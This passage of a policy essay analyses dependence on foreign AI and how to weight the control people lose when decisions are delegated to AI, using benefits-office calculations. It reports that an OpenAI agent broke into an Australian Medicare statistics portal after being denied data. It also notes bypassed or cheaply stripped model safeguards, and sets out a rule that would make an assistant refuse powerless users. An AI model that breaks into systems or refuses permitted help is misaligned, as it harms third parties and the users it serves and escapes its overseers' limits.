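The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to figures that Okolo and Raji collected, mostly from 2023 to 2025. China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents, the United States 14.2 percent, and all other countries about 16 percent. These measures are rough, because data centres vary greatly in size and many patents never lead to a product. But most governments that want advanced AI will have to get it from the United States or China. Training a leading model already costs millions of dollars, and forecasters expect the cost to reach $1 billion by 2027.

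In low-income countries, 27 percent of people use the internet, compared with 37 percent in Africa and 67 percent worldwide. The share of people who use online AI services themselves cannot be higher than this, and is probably much lower.

People who never use AI can still be subject to it, since an office in the capital can run their cases through a foreign model. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that AI systems will favour people whose lives leave records that a computer can check. For example, if a market trader deals in cash, a lender's AI can't verify her income and refuses her a loan. Without the loan she never opens the shop that would have produced records, and the next lender refuses her too. She keeps her work but loses access to credit, insurance and public programmes. Lechuga López and Lara offer no field evidence for this hypothesis.

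### When a company or its government cuts access

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic considered a general release too dangerous.

Anthropic's 12 closest launch partners for Mythos were all headquartered in the United States, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Of eight European national cyber agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test anything. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reports that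 large American banks had access while European ones waited. Indian payment companies were also asking for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It didn't name the countries, but the Financial Times did, citing one person familiar with the matter. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, though the list may be incomplete. All of these countries except India are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

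People in the excluded countries still got some benefit. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, and fixing a widely used program protects its users everywhere. Had Mythos been freely available, attackers could also have used it against them. But people outside the programme had no say over which software the partners checked first, so their protection, like the kind caseworker's favours, depended on someone else's goodwill.

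On 12 June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the flaws found that way minor.

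Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Wider access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

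The outage lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A benefits office that could switch to one of them overnight would have lost little, but one that had built its whole process around Fable 5 and dismissed its caseworkers would have had no way to decide claims. Neither the claimants nor their government could remove the officials who gave the order.

### A breach in Australia

A foreign AI system can also affect people whose government never chose to use it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a test file to the server.

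The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

The delay in telling Australia was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister gave to parliament:

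| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
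| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to send the email, at least 29 of them after it had recorded the incident. The Australian government then took nine days to inform its prime minister, so a domestic provider wouldn't have removed all the delay.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that he had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that day (*Press conference*, 2026). He set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. In November, at a senator's request, the minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The request worked because ministers answer to parliament, which OpenAI does not. Few prime ministers of small, poor countries could expect to reach OpenAI's chief executive so quickly.

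The breach also shows a gap in the per-delegation cost. Services Australia hadn't delegated anything, but OpenAI had given a research task to its own agent, and the effects fell on people who had no part in that decision, much like the effects of carbon emissions. A charge that covers only an office's own clients would leave these people out.

### What a downloaded model changes

Large, rich countries can also depend on foreign AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about American firms that use Chinese AI. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run a copy.

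The home-rental company Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese AI models and have not paid the developers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

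These firms chose Chinese models because the models were cheap and good enough, but the firms could have afforded American ones. A ministry in a poor country may not be able to. The committees' Republican chairs want the United States to build competing models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But the six-month estimate comes from DoorDash itself, and it shows that even a free model can be hard to replace.

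Downloading removes some of the ways in which a foreign provider can affect a benefits office:

| What might happen | Service rented from abroad | Copy on the office's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws it | The service stops | The copy keeps working |
| The provider alters it | Decisions may change without warning | Nothing changes until the office installs a new version |
| The provider raises the price | The office pays or switches | The office still pays only for computing and staff |
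| The model's values suit another country | The office can give it instructions | The office can retrain it, if it has the expertise |
| A claimant wants a refusal reversed | She needs someone with the power to do it | She needs someone with the power to do it |

The protection lasts only while the copy remains good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. An office without its own computers must also rent computing power, perhaps from a foreign company that can switch it off.

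The values built into a foreign AI model are harder to replace than the servers it runs on. The chairs warn that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions, which is similar to O'Neill and colleagues' complaint about Western models. But the chairs also write that someone can strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing. If so, users can change at least some of what developers build in. It is hard to know what to change, though, because ordinary tests may not reveal how a model will behave.

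Downloadable models also narrow gaps in access. In September an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Organisations that Anthropic had not given access to Mythos Preview in April could therefore download a comparable model five months later, but so could attackers. Around the same time, someone broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a downloadable model.

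### Whether a foreigner's loss counts

Suppose a company wants to change how its AI service treats missing documents. The change would save it $1 million, but 1 million claimants at home and 3 million abroad would each lose a tenth of a unit of influence over their benefits. The home claimants start with 4 units each. The foreign ones start with 1, partly because they can't vote in the company's country. If the charge is $5 per weighted unit, with η at 1 and 4 units as the reference, the result depends on who has standing:

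| How foreigners count | Weighted units lost | Charge | Does the change still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100,000 | $0.5 million | Yes |
| The same as people at home | 400,000 | $2 million | No |
| With a weight of 4 | 1,300,000 | $6.5 million | No |

All these numbers are invented. In this case, deciding who has standing is enough to reverse the decision, and equity weights would affect it only if the change saved between $2 million and $6.5 million.

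Governments have adopted versions of all three rules for carbon emissions. Under current US guidance, agencies should ignore harm abroad unless the law requires otherwise. The Biden administration counted a dollar of harm the same everywhere in its estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. Germany gives most foreigners' losses a weight above one.

The usual argument for counting only harm at home is that a government answers to its own citizens and spends their money. But if every government does this, their own citizens end up worse off. For example, if each tonne of carbon dioxide does $10 of harm to each of ten equal countries, a country that counts only its own $10 will refuse to spend $30 to prevent a tonne. If all ten spent the $30, each would avoid $100 of harm.

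That argument from mutual benefit applies only partly to AI. If Beijing did limit foreign access to its best models and counted only Chinese interests, it would ignore the losses of firms like DoorDash. Americans who object to that have a reason to count foreigners when Washington makes a similar decision. But a country with no AI to withhold has little to offer in return, so an agreement between powerful states would probably leave it out. The case for counting its citizens has to rest on the moral claim that their losses matter.

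The claim is strongest where a foreign system causes harm uninvited, as in the Medicare breach. It is weaker where a company stops providing a service it never promised to continue. In that case, the ministry that closed its appeals desk and relied on the service shares the responsibility. But the claimant agreed to none of this, and she bears the loss whoever is to blame.

A foreigner has no vote in the provider's country, which complicates the weighting of lost control in a way that doesn't arise with carbon. Her lack of a vote is the usual reason for leaving her out of that country's calculations, which can reduce her weight to zero. But it also suggests that she has little control over the provider, which is a reason to give her loss a higher weight and can raise it to 4.

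Governments can also distinguish domestic from foreign in different ways. The US carbon guidance uses location, so flood damage to a Brazilian nurse's house in Ohio counts as domestic. The June order used nationality, so the same nurse lost the right to use Fable 5. An analyst who gives standing only to "domestic" losses has to say which definition they are using.

A per-delegation cost exists because some people can't make a decision-maker take account of them, so it should probably give foreigners at least equal standing. The case for giving them higher weights is less certain. Most people in the world are poorer than the median American, but nobody has counted how many have less control than the average American. Some foreigners plainly have more control. Albanese, for example, got a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, which most American claimants would not get.

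### States and their citizens

A government and its citizens can have opposing interests in foreign AI, which talk of national dependence obscures. Suppose a government uses a foreign AI system to identify protesters and the provider withdraws it. The withdrawal would lower a measure of state power but make the protesters safer. If the government ran a downloaded model instead, the provider could not interfere, even though it may be the only outsider able to stop the government.

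When a state loses control, its citizens are harmed if they could have used the state to get something done. Australians can question ministers and vote them out, so they lose some control when their government learns late about a breach. Where people can do neither, the analyst should look directly at what happens to them and give the government's own loss no weight.

Weights based on national averages, like those in Germany's carbon costs, would make a similar mistake in both directions. In this invented example the average person has 2 units of influence in the dependent country and 4 in the provider's country, and 4 is the reference:

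| Person | Units of influence | Weight based on the person | Weight based on the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister in the dependent country | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Claimant in the dependent country | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claimant in the provider's country | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Large business customer in the provider's country | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |

The national weights give the minister's loss twice the weight of a loss to a claimant in the provider's country, although the minister has four times the claimant's influence. Lechuga López and Lara expect the same division within poor countries, where they think rich and well-connected people will stay part of an AI-run world economy while those at the bottom are shut out.

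Living in a powerful state may help an individual very little. On 12 June, American customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Access returned first to selected American firms, while ordinary American users had to wait.

### What foreign AI can add

Many people in poor countries have little control to lose to a foreign system, because no one provides the service it would replace. In Lechuga López and Lara's best case, people in remote places get the same medical, educational and legal expertise as those in the richest cities. This counts as a gain in control under Chin and colleagues' definition, since people can achieve goals they previously could not. A farmer who can find out how the law applies to her land can challenge an official who used to rely on her not knowing.

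Whether the gain survives a withdrawal depends on what was there before. Take two rural districts that adopt the same foreign medical AI. One has only a nurse. The other has a nurse and a doctor, and it dismisses the doctor to save money. The figures are invented:

| Patients treated correctly, out of 100 | District with no doctor | District that dismisses its doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 60 | 80 |
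| While the AI works | 80 | 85 |
| If the provider withdraws it | 60 | 60 |

The district that never had a doctor can't end up worse than it started, however unreliable the provider is. The other district gains only if the AI is available more than 80 percent of the time. With an outage of 19 days a year, the AI would still be available about 95 percent of the time, but a permanent withdrawal would leave that district worse off until it found another doctor.

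This is a strong argument against treating every use of foreign AI as a loss. The argument has limits even in the district with no doctor, because a government that can rent medical advice cheaply may never train doctors. The service also needs electricity, a connection and someone who can act on its answers. Lechuga López and Lara point out that an excellent plan for farming or medicine achieves little if local institutions can't carry it out.

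They consider a middle course most likely, in which AI mainly enriches people who are already well placed and others slowly lose relevance. In their worst case, rich countries stop needing poor countries' workers and markets. Colonial powers depended on the labour of the people they exploited, but an economy run by AI might not. This extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument about citizens and their own state to whole populations abroad, and is just as hard to test in advance.

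Comparing the two districts suggests that the charge for each delegation should depend on the alternatives it removes, wherever the provider is based. The district that dismisses its doctor would face a charge, and the one that never had a doctor would face little or none. A flat charge on foreign AI, or a high weight applied to every poor user, would treat both districts alike and might lead the provider to serve neither.

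## Calculating a weighted cost for one delegated decision

To weight the cost of handing one decision to an AI system, an analyst needs a value for the control each group loses, an estimate of the power each group starts with, and a value of η. The analyst also needs the benefits, because a loss can't show by itself whether delegating is a mistake. The calculation has seven steps:

1. List everyone who loses control over the decision and everyone who gains from the delegation, including people outside the organisation.
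2. Put a money value on each group's loss and each group's benefit, without weights.
3. Estimate how much power each group has over this kind of decision before the delegation.
4. Choose how fast the value of control falls as power rises, and the level of power at which the weight equals one.
5. Multiply each group's losses and benefits by its weight.
6. Repeat the calculation with other values for anything uncertain.
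7. Report the weighted and unweighted totals together, next to each group's own gains and losses.

Nobody publishes the figures that steps 2 and 3 call for, so every number in the examples below is invented.

### The benefits office, worked through

The office is deciding whether to hand its eligibility decisions to an AI service. For each decision, three groups would gain and lose these amounts:

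| Group | Power | Benefit | Control lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100 | 8 cents | 2 cents | +6 |
| Caseworkers | 50 | None | 3 cents | −3 |
| Claimants | 20 | 6 cents | 5 cents | +1 |
| Total | | 14 cents | 10 cents | +4 |

Officials gain by spending less on staff time, and claimants gain by getting an answer sooner. Claimants also lose roughly 5 cents per decision on average, assuming that one in 1,000 needs a caseworker who can correct a wrong decision or make an exception, and that having one is worth $50 to her. Because this loss already includes uncorrected errors, an analyst should not also subtract them from the benefits. The estimate leaves out the loss of any say that claimants had over the rules.

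Without weights, the delegation passes, with 14 cents of benefits against 10 cents of lost control.

Now set η at 1 and take the caseworkers' 50 units as the reference. Officials have twice as much power as that, so their weight is 0.5. Claimants have two-fifths as much, so theirs is 2.5. The weighted loss is:

(0.5 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (2.5 × 5) = 16.5 cents

An analyst who compares this with the unweighted benefits of 14 cents will reject the delegation. That is the same mistake as weighting the harm from carbon but not the cost of preventing it. With the same weights, the benefits are:

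(0.5 × 8) + (2.5 × 6) = 19 cents

The delegation passes again, by 2.5 cents.

The officials' benefit may belong in another row. Officials don't keep what they save on staff, so some or all of the 8 cents goes to taxpayers. If taxpayers have 50 units of power on average, their weight is 1, so the weighted benefits rise to 23 cents and the net gain rises to 6.5 cents.

### What could reverse the result

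At η = 1.4, the weighted benefits are about 24.7 cents and the weighted losses about 21.8 cents, so the delegation still passes. It also passes at every other value of η, because claimants gain a net 1 cent and a higher weight only increases that gain.

The result is much more fragile if the analyst has misjudged the claimants' loss. Suppose having a caseworker is worth $70 to the claimant who needs one, so that claimants lose 7 cents a decision and end up 1 cent behind:

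| η | Net gain if claimants lose 5 cents | Net gain if claimants lose 7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | −4.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | −7.8 |

At η = 1, the officials' weighted gain of 3 cents offsets the caseworkers' loss of 3 cents, so the result depends only on whether claimants gain or lose. An office with a limited research budget should therefore find out what claimants lose before it studies η.

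So far, a group's money and its control have had the same weight. That is an assumption. The weights come from power, but the benefits are mostly money and time, and income may be a better guide to what those are worth. If officials earn $120,000, claimants have $20,000 and the reference income is $60,000, income weights at η = 1 are 0.5 and 3. The losses stay at 16.5 cents in each of these cases:

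| Weights on the benefits | Officials | Claimants | Weighted benefits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for control | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19 cents | 2.5 |
| Based on income | 0.5 | 3 | 22 cents | 5.5 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 14 cents | −2.5 |

If the officials' weight stays at 0.5, the delegation passes as long as the weight on the claimants' benefits is at least 2.1.

A good argument for shared weights is that they preserve the claimants' own judgment of the trade. If claimants would willingly give up 5 cents' worth of control to get 6 cents' worth of faster service, the delegation makes them better off by that judgment. Shared weights multiply both amounts by 2.5, so the delegation still counts as a gain. Weighting only the lost control turns the claimants' gain of 1 cent into a loss of 6.5 cents. That might be justified if people undervalue control until they need it, but an analyst who believes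 this should openly raise the 5-cent figure instead of correcting it through a weight.

The argument depends on how the analyst arrived at the 5 cents. A claimant might offer to pay $50 for help that an official would pay $250 for, because she has less money. An analyst can avoid this by using one price for both groups, as governments do when they value deaths. But a single price already acts as a weight, so adding a control weight may partly adjust for the same disadvantage twice.

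### Adding a human appeal

The office could keep someone with the power to overrule the AI service. If one in 1,000 claimants appeals and each appeal takes $20 of staff time, this costs officials an average of 2 cents per decision. If four in five of the claimants who need help then get it, the claimants' loss falls from 5 cents to 1 cent per decision. At η = 1, the net gain rises from 2.5 cents to 11.5 cents.

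The unweighted gain also rises, from 4 cents to 6, so the office should offer the appeal even if it rejects weighting altogether. How much the appeal achieves depends on who uses it:

| Appeals per 1,000 decisions | Cost to officials | Claimants' loss | Unweighted net gain | Weighted net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal available | None | 5 cents | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 (most who need it don't apply) | 0.4 cents | 4.2 cents | 4.4 | 4.3 |
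| 1 (everyone who needs it applies) | 2 cents | 1 cent | 6 | 11.5 |
| 10 (nine of them without good reason) | 20 cents | 1 cent | −12 | 2.5 |

Most of the potential gain is lost because take-up is low. AI assistants that write appeals could raise it, but they could also produce the flood of appeals in the last row. The office might cope by having a clerk check each appeal, at $2 each, before anyone spends $20 on it. The cost would then be 4 cents a decision, and the weighted net gain would be 10.5.

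If the appeal costs officials between 4 and 20 cents, it is worthwhile by the weighted total but not by the unweighted one. The analyst should show both totals in that range, because the choice depends on how much the people in charge think they should spend to protect claimants' control.

### When an AI system refuses the people it should protect

A per-delegation cost could also be a penalty in an AI system's own calculation of what to do. Take a claimant who asks an AI assistant to decide which of her expenses to declare and to fill in the form. The help is worth 6 cents to her, and she gives up 3 cents' worth of control. An official makes a similar request, with the same benefit and loss:

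| Who asks | Weight on the loss only | Weight on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the AI helps | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the AI helps |
| Claimant | 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so the AI refuses | 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, so the AI helps |

If the rule weights only the loss, the assistant refuses to help the claimant because she has little power, but it helps the official. The rule would even let it help him with a task that leaves him worse off, as long as the benefit was more than half the loss.

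*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) explains why such refusals could be harmful. It argues that unequal access to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps for a user, could become a new source of inequality. Some people may have no agent, or have worse or fewer agents than their rivals. An agent could fill in a poor person's forms and look for benefits she doesn't know she can claim. People on low incomes could gain most from this help because administrative hurdles harm them most.

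If only affluent people have good agents, the same technology widens the gap. Sharp and colleagues fear that public services might be redesigned around agents, leaving people without one worse off than before. They also cite studies in which more capable agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. A claimant whose assistant refuses to help her could face an office, and perhaps a landlord, whose agents have no such restriction. The paper analyzes possibilities and doesn't measure how much agents help claimants today.

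The simplest way to avoid the perverse refusals is to leave weights out when the person asking is the one who gains and loses. Any weight on her loss also belongs on her benefit, so it can't change whether the benefit is larger. Without weights, the assistant doesn't need to guess how powerful she is, which helps because it usually can't check who is writing. If it refused powerless people more often, claimants would learn to say they were lawyers.

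People can still hand over too much to an assistant. A claimant who lets one fill in every form may never learn the rules, and users in the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues tended to approve of conversations that put their independence at risk. But an assistant that refuses to fill in the forms also takes a choice away from her. OpenAI's guidance for its models, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. It tells the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It lists failing to support people who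 need access to important resources as one of the costs of being unhelpful.

Weights become useful when one party delegates and somebody else loses control, as when the office hands over decisions about claimants.

### Who ends up paying the charge

If the cost is a charge in money, it should cover only the effects on other people, because the office already bears its own gains and losses. Weighted amounts are in caseworkers' cents, and a cent belonging to officials has a weight of 0.5, so the office pays 2 cents for each weighted cent.

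| Amount per decision, in officials' cents | Without an appeal | With an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' own net gain | 6 | 4 |
| Charge for other people's losses only | 31 | 11 |
| Charge for other people's losses minus their benefits | 1 | −19 (the office receives money) |

The delegation passes the weighted test in both cases, but a charge for losses alone still stops it, because the charge repeats the one-sided mistake of counting losses without gains.

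The charge in the last row gives the office the right incentives but would be hard to administer. An office that received 19 cents a decision for helping claimants would have a reason to exaggerate the help. A cautious government might reduce the charge to zero instead of paying the office. The office would then keep 5 cents a decision without an appeal and 4 cents with one, so it would drop the appeal. In that case, requiring the appeal by law would be simpler.

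The office may also pass the charge on to claimants. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable for a tax, from the people who bear its cost once prices and wages have adjusted. Economists call this distribution of the cost the tax's incidence. Claimants gain only 1 cent from the delegation, so if the office recovers 2 cents from them, perhaps by closing a phone line, they are worse off than without the delegation, even though the charge was supposed to protect them.

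Faivre and Cen answer a general version of this objection by pointing out that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, so that customers buy less of whatever causes the harm. That is reasonable for someone who can use less electricity, but it doesn't work for claimants, who can't choose an office that uses less AI.

The money also doesn't automatically reach the people who lost control. Faivre and Cen note that a government can spend tax revenue on unrelated things unless the law reserves it for a purpose. If an 11-cent charge goes into the general budget, claimants regain no control, even though 2 cents of it would pay for the appeal.

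A charge on the AI company, like a charge on every use of AI, could raise the price claimants pay for help with their appeals. The company might also stop serving places where the charge exceeds its profit. Sharp and colleagues warn that heavy regulation could make developers withdraw from smaller jurisdictions, and that having no agent may be worse than an imperfect or expensive one.

### Who may set the weights

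If claimants lose 7 cents a decision, the delegation passes at η = 0.4 and fails at η = 0.5. Nobody could tell which value is right from the available evidence, yet the choice between them determines whether claimants keep their caseworkers. An AI company that builds a value into its model makes that choice for every office that uses the model.

The leading companies have published rules on concentrated power for their models. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic worries in *Claude's Constitution* that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, says the document's most striking feature is that it encourages Claude to refuse.

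Anthropic gives Claude three main tests of whether power is legitimate: whether someone gains or uses it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. A benefits office that lawfully and publicly replaces its caseworkers with AI would probably pass all three. The tests are much better suited to identifying a coup than a slow loss of control in which everyone follows the law.

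A company that sets control weights could easily be open about them by publishing η, the groups and the power estimates. It would be harder to hold accountable, because the claimants whose losses it weights can't vote it out and usually aren't its customers.

In its document, Anthropic already asks Claude to weigh such losses, though without numbers. The document lists equal treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups, in no particular order, among the things to consider when values conflict. Anyone setting a control weight has to decide how to balance these two. Leaving that balance to the model's judgment allows for unusual cases, but outsiders can't check a judgment as they can check a published weight.

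Other critics question the company's authority. An article in Lawfare points out that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and argues that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. When Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it) disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. Anthropic also notes on its *Claude's Constitution* web page that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so a published weight might not apply to every model an office could buy. Such weights could also change quickly. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it far too early to make the document hard to amend. That is sensible for a draft on such difficult questions, but it gives claimants little security.

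OpenAI is more reluctant to have its models weigh the interests of society. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including facilitating human agency. Mowshowitz reports that the earlier commitments remain unchanged. But in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It says that training them to obey only instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

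This avoids giving the company's weights to everyone, but someone else must then choose them. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build services on its models), then instructions from users. In our example the office or its supplier is the developer, and a claimant who never talks to the system isn't even a user. The office or supplier could choose the weights within OpenAI's fixed rules, although it gains most from the delegation.

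OpenAI's leaders argue in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, that competition between AI companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition gives this choice only to the offices that pick the supplier, and an office that wants to delegate has a reason to prefer a supplier whose system puts a low weight on claimants' losses. Competition could therefore push the weights down.

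A legislature has a better claim to set the weights, since voters can replace it. But it may listen least to the people the weights are supposed to protect, and foreigners can't vote for it. Sharp and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate, to find out which inequalities in AI agents people consider unacceptable. An assembly on control weights could reserve seats for claimants, although somebody would still have to decide how many.

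It may be easier to make the choice of η matter less often. A legislature could let an office delegate without further approval if the benefits exceed the losses at every η from 0 to 2. The delegation passes that test if claimants lose 5 cents but fails if they lose 7 cents, in which case a minister who answers to parliament would have to decide and give reasons. The test still depends on the estimates of loss, so someone other than the office should make them.

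### Protections that need no weights

Some protections work without anyone choosing η. In the example, they compare with a weighted total as follows:

| Approach | Result | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | Passes by 2.5 cents, or by 11.5 with an appeal | Estimates of power and a value of η | Hides the caseworkers' loss |
| Floor: claimants may lose at most 2 cents a decision | Passes only with an appeal | A limit and an estimate of claimants' loss | Can block delegations that claimants want |
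| Right of appeal | Unweighted gain rises from 4 cents to 6 | Someone with the time and power to overrule the AI | Helps only people who use it |
| Separate table of gains and losses | No verdict | An estimate for each group | Leaves the decision to whoever reads it |

The separate table shows that only caseworkers end up worse off, which neither total reveals, so the office can see whom it might compensate. But the table won't stop officials who ignore claimants anyway, whereas a right of appeal lets a claimant act without first persuading anyone that her loss matters.

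Unlike a weighted total, a floor applies no matter how much money the AI service saves, which also makes it rigid. Claimants might happily give up 5 cents' worth of control for a service worth a dollar to them, but the floor in the table would rule out that trade unless the office also offered an appeal.

The best case for weights is a protection that costs more than its unweighted benefit, but there they face the same objection as income weights, that a direct payment might be cheaper. Suppose the appeal costs officials 10 cents a decision and still saves claimants 4 cents. At η = 1 the appeal passes the weighted test, because the claimants' 4 cents counts as 10 and the officials' 10 cents counts as 5. But officials could drop the appeal and pay every claimant 7 cents, which would leave both groups 3 cents better off than the appeal does.

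This answer has a flaw when the loss is one of control. Splitting $70 among 1,000 claimants gives each 7 cents, and the one who needed a caseworker still has no rent money. The office could promise her the whole $70 instead, but it would first have to identify her by checking whether its own decision was wrong, which is most of what an appeal does. Cash would also leave her dependent on people who could later stop paying it.

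The office could give claimants another kind of control, such as seats on the board that sets its rules, but this is harder than sending money. Claimants would need time and expertise to use the seats, and those who most need help might be least able to attend. Officials could overrule the board or convene it less often. Influence over the rules is also partly positional, so votes claimants gain would come at the landlords' expense.

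An appeal avoids most of these problems because it gives a claimant power over her own case without taking any from other claimants or landlords. An office that can provide one for 2 cents a decision hardly needs weights to justify it. Weights matter more where no such remedy is available, for example when a foreign company changes its model and the claimants have nobody to appeal to.
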